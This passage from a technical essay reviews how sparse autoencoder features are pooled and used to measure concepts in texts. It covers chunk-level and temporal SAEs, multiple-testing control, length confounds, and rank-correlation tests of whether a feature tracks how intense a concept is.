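- Joint-Chunk reconstructs μ_A with all of its features and also predicts μ_B with the first half of them. In the main experiments, the first task has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2.

Training an SAE to reconstruct an average still rewards it for encoding words and formatting that survive the averaging. Training it to predict the neighbouring chunk mainly rewards it for encoding what the two chunks share, such as their subject. All three SAEs had 65,536 features and were trained on the same billion tokens as two token-level SAEs. One of these was an ordinary SAE, and the other was a temporal SAE, which is trained to keep some features steady from token to token. For most tests, the token-level SAEs encoded each token separately, and their feature activations were then averaged across tokens.

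| Test | Chunk-level SAE | Better token-level SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features that represent a general concept | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) | 17.2% (ordinary) |
| Finding another chunk of the same document | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) | 64.1% (temporal) |
| Detecting a change of plan without cue words | 66% (Mean-Chunk) | under 5% (both) |
| Similar papers that share a field | 70.6% (Cross-Chunk) | 67.8% (temporal) |

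In the first test, a language model read ten texts that strongly activated a randomly chosen feature and judged whether at least six shared a concept that no surface pattern could explain. Averaging alone doubled the share of features that passed.

But averaging made little difference to how well the SAEs grouped scientific papers by field. The last row shows how often a paper's closest matches came from the same field, such as economics or physics. The ordinary SAE scored 66.7%, Mean-Chunk 66.6% and Cross-Chunk 70.6%, so Cross-Chunk's improvement came from predicting the neighbour. When papers from later years were classified by a vote among their ten closest earlier papers, the field was correct 77.4% of the time with Cross-Chunk, 74.5% with the ordinary SAE and 73.6% with Mean-Chunk.

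Cross-Chunk's lead in finding chunks of the same document is less surprising, because it was trained on nearly the same task. The test did control for shared vocabulary and length, since the query and the right answer had few words in common and all 748 wrong answers were as long as the right one.

The third test concerns backtracking, where someone revises a plan after hitting an obstacle. Cue words like "wait" are an unreliable sign of backtracking, since either can occur without the other. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues chose the feature that best detected backtracking, then had a language model rewrite the test passages to keep the change of plan but remove the cue words, including those on which the token-level features had fired. Because this design targets the weaknesses of the token-level SAEs, the gap between 66% and 5% probably overstates the difference on ordinary text. Wang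 and colleagues defend it by arguing that someone searching for examples of reasoning will want the ones without obvious cues.

Wang and colleagues also compared two pooling methods directly in this experiment. They first counted a token-level SAE as detecting backtracking if its feature's maximum activation over all tokens exceeded a cut-off. They then averaged the activations within chunks of 128 tokens, took the highest chunk average, and set a new cut-off so that the feature again fired on at most 5% of background documents. With the ordinary SAE, the detection rate on the original passages fell by 31 percentage points, while the rate of correctly rejecting passages with the cue words but no change of plan rose by 24 points. Averaging weakens the signal from isolated words whether or not they are evidence of the concept. The results for the temporal SAE changed by less than five points.

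Cross-Chunk also changes what the size of an activation means. In the other SAEs, an activation is a coefficient in the reconstruction of the input, whereas in Cross-Chunk it contributes to a prediction of a different passage. Suppose that passages with 5 units of anger have neighbours with 3 units on average. The prediction with the lowest squared error is 3, so the anger feature will learn to contribute about 3. If outbursts are usually brief, it will contribute even less on passages that contain one. This may be ideal for finding related documents, but someone measuring anger wants to know how much is in the passage itself.

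### Features that stay steady

The temporal SAE in that comparison comes from *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026). It encodes every token separately, like an ordinary SAE, but is trained so that some features stay active over longer stretches of text. In a sentence about how plants turn sunlight into energy, a feature for plant biology should be active throughout, while one for plural nouns should fire only on words like "plants".

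A fifth of the features are "high-level", and they must reconstruct the hidden state reasonably well on their own. The remaining features fill in what is missing. Training uses pairs of adjacent tokens from many different texts. Let z_t be the list of high-level activations at a token, z_{t−1} the list at the token before it, and s the cosine similarity of two lists. An extra term in the loss is

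−log( exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1})) / sum of exp(s(z_t, z′)) )

where z′ runs over the preceding tokens of all the pairs in the batch, including z_{t−1} itself. A second term does the same in the other direction. The loss is low when a token's high-level features resemble those of its own neighbour more than those of tokens from other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could satisfy the requirement by keeping the same features active everywhere.

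Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. On exam questions, the high-level features grouped tokens by subject and by question, while the other features grouped them mostly by part of speech. The researchers also joined a Latin passage by Newton, a genetics question and an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita into one text. The most active features changed smoothly from one passage to the next, whereas in a Matryoshka SAE they changed almost from token to token.

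The choice of pooling method matters less when a feature's activation is steady across tokens. If the activation is 3 on every token, its maximum, mean and last value are all 3. That may be why averaging within chunks made little difference to the temporal SAE in the backtracking test. But the temporal SAE's steadier features were not more general by Wang and colleagues' measure, which 16.8% of them passed, compared with 17.2% of the ordinary SAE's features. The temporal SAE found more of the original reasoning passages than any other SAE but did poorly once the cue words were removed.

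The training also doesn't require activations to stay the same size across tokens. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so the extra loss would be the same if every high-level activation doubled from one token to the next. The loss would change if only the anger feature's activation doubled, because the proportions would be different. A sudden outburst in a calm review is this kind of change, so the loss pushes the SAE toward smoothing it out, though nobody has tested whether this happens.

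### Tests against graded ratings

Most of these experiments only record whether a concept is present. Balasubramanian and Feizi use a concept-detection test with texts that express a concept, unrelated texts, and harder cases that are on the same topic but avoid the concept. For a feature about JSON, a harder case could be a text about code that never mentions JSON. The test does not distinguish texts with a little of the concept from texts with a lot. Wang and colleagues' steering experiment uses a scale from 0 to 100 to rate how far the model's output moves towards a concept when they add the decoder vector, but this rating does not use the feature's activations on ordinary text.

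Der and colleagues had the right kind of data for a graded test. They looked for features linked to evil, hallucination and sycophancy by giving a model opposite instructions, for example to flatter the user or to be honest. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored how strongly each response expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. They used the scores only to filter the responses, dropping those that ended up on the wrong side of 50, and ranked features by

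average activation with the trait / average activation without it

For evil, the highest ratio was 326 for the turn-averaged SAE and 203 for the ordinary SAE with summed activations. Responses that Haiku scored 55 and 95 both counted as evil, so a feature that only detects whether a response is evil could have a very high ratio. Correlating the pooled activations with Haiku's scores, using only the responses above 50, would have tested whether either SAE tracks the strength of the trait.

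Pooling can also interfere with measuring a trait. Der and colleagues used the same method to look for features linked to conciseness, comparing short answers with thorough ones. If the thorough answers were five times as long, a feature that fired at the same rate and strength in both would have a short-to-thorough ratio of 0.2 with the sum and 1 with the mean. A feature for concise writing would appear linked to conciseness under the sum only if it fired more than five times as much per token in the short answers.

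## How should a study of texts use and report activations?

Two research programmes already use SAE features as data about texts. For most purposes, both record only whether a feature fired anywhere in the text. Jacob Carlson of Harvard University treats this as the measurement in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (draft of November 2026). Jiang and colleagues use it mainly to find what is worth measuring by other means.

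### Testing thousands of features at once

Economists often ask people open questions and then code the answers by hand, which limits them to the topics they thought of beforehand. Carlson takes the topics from an SAE instead. Each answer goes through a language model and gets a 1 for every SAE feature that fires on at least one token and a 0 for every other feature. The researcher then tests each feature separately, for example to see whether an experimental treatment changed the share of answers in which that feature fires.

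The framework ignores activation magnitude because researchers don't understand it well enough to interpret it as a quantity. It instead records each feature as a one or a zero for each text, so a feature's average is the share of texts that have it. Readers can interpret a rise of 10 percentage points in that share, but not a rise of 0.4 activation units. Using zeros and ones also rules out extreme values, which must be rare for the framework's statistical guarantees to hold when there are far more features than texts.

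Testing this many features can produce many false positives. Suppose a treatment affects 100 features out of 10,000. Even if testing each at the usual 5% level found all 100 real effects, it would also flag about 495 false ones, so 83% of the findings would be wrong. Carlson instead limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries. With k = 5 and a 5% level, the chance that five or more of the reported effects are false is at most 5% in large samples.

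One of his applications is an experiment by Peter Andre and colleagues on how Americans explained the surge in inflation of 2021 and 2022. Some participants read an expert account that blamed pent-up demand after the pandemic. The next day, they explained the inflation in their own words. Andre and colleagues coded 16 kinds of explanation by hand and found that reading this account made people 37.8 percentage points more likely to mention pent-up demand and 7.9 points less likely to mention the energy crisis.

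Carlson reanalysed 758 of the answers with 5,420 features. He found that the treatment affected 162 features at k = 5 and 106 at the stricter k = 1. A feature for words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" rose by nearly as much as the hand-coded category. No feature specifically about energy fell, but several about the war in Ukraine and international actors did, so the treatment may have drawn people away from global explanations in general. The hand-coding had missed increases in features for greed and for Biden taking office.

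### Strong activations for labels, all activations for counts

The framework does use magnitude when it labels features. For each feature it has found to change, it takes the ten answers with the highest maximum activation and marks their active tokens with a strength from 1 to 10, leaving out tokens below a quarter of that answer's maximum. Claude then writes a short label, with instructions to give more weight to the stronger tokens. This weighting makes sense because strong activations tend to fit a feature's label better than weak ones.

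The label comes from the ten answers in which the feature fires most strongly, but any answer in which it fires at all counts as a 1. A "greed" feature might fire strongly in a few answers about greed and weakly in many answers about consumer demand. A treatment that makes people talk about demand would then appear to make them talk about greed.

Carlson checks for such mismatches on held-out answers. Another language model is given the label and an answer, and classifies whether the concept is present. The label's score is the share of answers where this classification matches whether the feature fired, and his main figures show only labels that score above 0.75. This threshold is a weak filter for rare features. Suppose the greed feature fires in 10% of answers, but only 2% are really about greed, and the checking model identifies exactly those. The two agree on 92% of answers, so the label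 passes, even though the feature's specificity is 20%. The paper also defines scores that would reveal the low specificity, but reports accuracy in its applications. A study that relies on presence should report the specificity of every feature it discusses.

### Finding a difference with features, then measuring it differently

Jiang and colleagues compare datasets by the share of documents in which each feature fires. They tested this method on film descriptions of known genres and chatbot answers rewritten in known tones. GPT-5 scored from 0 to 1 how well the five features with the largest differences matched the true difference. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. Descriptions of the difference from a language model asked directly scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones.

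They then compared Grok-4 with nine other recent models. The features suggested that Grok-4 more often clarifies ambiguities and invites further interaction. A judge model read every response and confirmed both tendencies, with Grok-4 ahead of the closest competitor by 20 and 46 percentage points. Finding differences with language models alone cost two to eight times as much.

The judge measured both percentages, and the SAE features were used only to find a possible difference. An error in a label or a few stray activations could therefore waste some effort but would be unlikely to end up in the result. In Carlson's framework, by contrast, the reported effect is the change in how often the feature fires.

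Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that a researcher didn't know to look for, and less useful for detecting concepts named in advance. They review one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, including whether a tweet is happy, in which classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the hidden states directly. In another, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. An SAE computes its reconstruction from a token's hidden state, so the reconstruction can't contain more information about the token than the hidden state does. A researcher who already wants to measure anger should therefore consider asking a language model to rate it, and use the SAE to find what else differs between the texts.

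### Where the maximum matters

Jiang and colleagues had a reason for pooling by maximum, but they did not investigate the alternatives thoroughly, and their paper lists the pooling method among the choices that others could improve. The choice makes no difference for three of their four tasks: comparing datasets, finding features that occur together, and clustering documents. They binarise activations for these tasks, and at a threshold of zero the maximum, mean and sum all give the same result.

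Jiang and colleagues keep the magnitudes only for retrieval, which ranks texts by a property such as hedging. Their method finds features whose labels resemble the query and scores each text by a weighted sum of those features' maximum activations. It clearly beat the strongest baseline on three of six collections (chatbot responses, reasoning traces and short stories), roughly tied on two, and lost on users' prompts. The paper doesn't report a version with binarised activations, so the comparison doesn't show whether using the magnitudes helped.

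One of the worst results was for a query about angry, hostile or aggressive language. The SAE's average precision was 0.176, compared with 0.462 for the baseline. The feature whose label best matched the query was about hostile actions rather than hostile language. Searching an SAE's dictionary for "anger" can turn up the wrong feature in the same way.

The method also failed to group tweets by sentiment or emotion at any setting the team tried, although they kept only features with relevant labels. General-purpose text embeddings failed too, although models trained specifically for these tasks do well. The team measured the similarity of two texts by the overlap between their active features. If an SAE has thirty features for kinds of sadness and two for surprise, a tweet about grief and a tweet about loneliness may share no active features, and the clusters will separate kinds of sadness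 instead of separating sadness from surprise. The same method did separate positive from negative news paragraphs that a language model had written for the purpose.

The failure counts against measuring sadness by the number of active "sadness" features, since that number depends on how finely the dictionary divides the concept. It is not evidence that magnitudes carry no information about emotion, because Jiang and colleagues had binarised the features.

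### What each summary estimates

For example, two groups might each have 100 texts that are 100 tokens long. In group X, an anger feature fires in 60 texts, on five tokens in each, always with an activation of 3. In group Y, it fires in 30 texts, on one token in each, with an activation of 8.

| Summary | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts in which the feature fires | 60% | 30% |
| Mean peak activation | 1.8 | 2.4 |
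| Mean activation per token | 0.09 | 0.024 |

The feature fires in more of X's texts, and X has almost four times as much activation per token as Y, but Y has the higher average peak. A report that "anger was higher in group Y" would be true only of the average peak. Researchers should therefore choose the quantity that their research question is about before looking at the results.

A researcher can also calculate the mean activation per token across several texts in two ways. One is to average the texts' means, which gives every text the same weight. The other is to divide the total activation by the total number of tokens, which gives longer texts more weight. The 10-token complaint and its 100-token extension from earlier have means of 0.8 and 0.08. The first method gives 0.44 for the pair, and the second gives 16/110, or about 0.15.

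Even the share of texts is the share in which the feature fires, which can differ from the share that contain the concept. If the concept is present in a share π of the texts, and the feature fires in a share s of those and a share f of the others, then

share in which it fires = πs + (1 − π)f

Let the feature fire in 60% of angry texts and 10% of calm ones. If 20% of one group's texts are angry, it fires in 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20% of them, which is correct only by coincidence. If 40% of another group's texts are angry, it fires in 30%. The true difference of 20 points has shrunk to 10, because the errors multiply it by s − f, which is 0.5 here. With estimates of s and f from a sample of texts that people have rated, a researcher can undo this by calculating

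π = (share in which it fires − f) / (s − f)

For the second group, this gives (0.3 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.4, the correct share.

Readers need enough detail to work out which of these quantities a study reports. At a minimum, they need to know the SAE and layer, the threshold, the pooling rule, whether the first token is included, and the distribution of text lengths in each group.

### How a difference in length becomes a finding

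The correction assumes that f is the same in both groups. Suppose instead that nobody in either group expresses anger and the feature fires by accident on one token in a thousand. One group writes 100 tokens per answer and the other writes 300. By the length formula, the feature fires in 9.5% of the short answers and 25.9% of the long ones. The study would wrongly report that anger is 16 percentage points more common in the second group.

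Most standard safeguards would not catch this. With 300 answers per group, the difference is about 5.4 standard errors. A strict correction for testing 5,420 features requires about 4.4, so the false finding would still be statistically significant. Such corrections protect against chance differences between samples, but this difference would appear in every new sample.

Carlson recommends placebo tests, in which the researcher assigns texts to groups at random and checks how many features appear to differ. Random assignment gives both groups similar lengths, so the placebo test won't reveal a length effect in the real comparison. Randomising the original treatment doesn't remove this effect if the treatment makes people write more. The label check could also miss the problem. If the checking model correctly labels every answer as not angry, its labels still match the feature on about 82%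 of answers, above the cut-off of 75%.

If the accidental activations come in runs of five tokens, the feature fires in only about 2% of the short answers and 6% of the long ones. That difference is about 2.4 standard errors, too small to be significant after the strict correction. The size of the problem therefore varies by feature.

In one analysis without a comparison group, Carlson removes the half of the features that fire most often, because many of them respond to ordinary grammar. He argues that comparing two groups already controls for such features, since they fire in both. That is true only if the groups write texts of similar length.

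His analysis of an experiment on writing with ChatGPT partly controls for length by cutting emails to at most 1,500 characters, though emails under that limit still differ in length. Across 138 emails, he found 128 features that access to ChatGPT affected. Length would not easily explain some of these. Features for the phrase "I hope this email finds you well" are too specific to result from length alone, and features for exclamation marks and informal words became less common, whereas extra length would make them more common. A rise in linking phrases such as "in addition" is less convincing, because a longer email has more places for them.

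There are several ways to remove or reduce the effect:

- **Equal lengths.** Using only the first 100 tokens of every answer gives 9.5% in both groups. The study then measures what people write at the start, and misses anger that comes later.
- **A higher threshold.** If this cuts accidental firing to one token in ten thousand, the shares fall to 1% and 3%. It also removes some weak activations on real anger.
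- **The share of tokens.** This is 0.1% in both groups whatever their length, but it measures how much of the text activates the feature, not how many texts do.

Controlling for length in a regression is riskier in an experiment. If the treatment changes how much people write, comparing answers of equal length may compare different kinds of people. A simpler check is to plot, within one group, the share of texts in which the feature fires against text length. If that share rises with length even among texts in which readers find none of the concept, length affects the measurement.

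### How to test a claim about intensity

A study needs a separate test, for its own feature and kind of text, before it can say that one group's reviews are *angrier* rather than that more of them contain anger. The graded tests described earlier don't provide this for a feature that a researcher has just picked from a dictionary. For an anger feature in restaurant reviews, the test could start with 200 reviews of 100 tokens each, all containing some anger, from mild irritation to fury. Equal lengths rule out the length effect, and including only angry reviews rules out the possibility that the feature merely separates angry texts from calm ones.

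In a stricter version, every review is the same neutral text with one angry sentence in the same place, and the reviews differ only in how angry that sentence is. This also holds the topic, position and amount of angry text constant.

Next, several people rate how angry each writer is, without seeing the activations. A language model can do most of the rating if its scores agree with people's on a sample. It should not be the model whose hidden states the SAE takes as input, because a misreading by that model could affect both the rating and the activation and make them agree. The raters should also say how *sure* they are that the writer is angry. If activations follow this certainty more closely than the anger ratings, the feature may reflect confidence that the writer is angry instead of the degree of anger. To distinguish the two, the set has to include some reviews that rate high on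 one scale and low on the other.

The researcher can then calculate the rank correlation between the ratings and the activations of that one feature. Ranks are suitable because the unit of activation is arbitrary. For n texts without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a text's two ranks. Here is an example with six reviews:

| Anger rating | Activation | Rank by rating | Rank by activation | d² |
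|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Using one feature avoids comparing activations on different scales. A high ρ means that the angrier of two reviews usually has the higher activation. It doesn't show that an activation of 8 means twice as much anger as 4, because ρ depends only on rank order.

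A study should report the correlation both with and without the reviews on which the feature is zero, and how many of those reviews there are. This helps readers tell whether the correlation reflects how often the feature fires or how strongly. If the feature fires on only 40 of the 200 reviews, a high correlation among those 40 is little evidence about the other 160. If the researcher includes the zeros, the correlation could come entirely from the feature firing on more of the furious reviews, even if it fires no more strongly on them.

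The texts used to choose a feature can't be used to test it. With 50 reviews, the rank correlation of an unrelated feature typically varies by about 0.14 around zero, but the best of 10,000 such features would reach about 0.5 by chance. On 50 new reviews, that feature's correlation would average zero. If the new reviews are about a different subject, such as hotels, the test can also rule out features that only follow the vocabulary of restaurant complaints.

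The uncertainty in ρ also depends on the number of texts. If ρ is 0.5 on 50 new reviews, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.25 and 0.7. With 200 reviews, the range narrows to about 0.4 to 0.6.

Repeating the test with a second SAE can rule out accidents of a particular training run, such as an unusual decoder direction or a specific feature that has absorbed part of the general one. A failure to reproduce the result is harder to interpret, because the second SAE may lack the relevant feature. Jiang and colleagues repeated some of their tests with smaller SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. With the 16,000-feature SAE, they found none of the correlations they had planted in a set of texts. One of these linked Croatian text with emojis, and the SAE had no feature whose label mentioned Croatian or Slavic. A second SAE therefore counts against a result only if it has a feature that fires on roughly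 the same texts but doesn't follow the ratings.

Finally, the researcher should report the correlation under several pooling rules, including the maximum, the mean, the share of active tokens and the average activation on active tokens. If the ratings correlate only with the share of active tokens, angrier reviews activate the feature on more tokens but not more strongly. If they correlate with the maximum but not with the average on active tokens, the result depends on the highest activation in each review, and the researcher should check whether the tokens with those activations express anger. A researcher who tries all four rules and reports only the strongest correlation has again selected a result on the texts that were supposed to test it.
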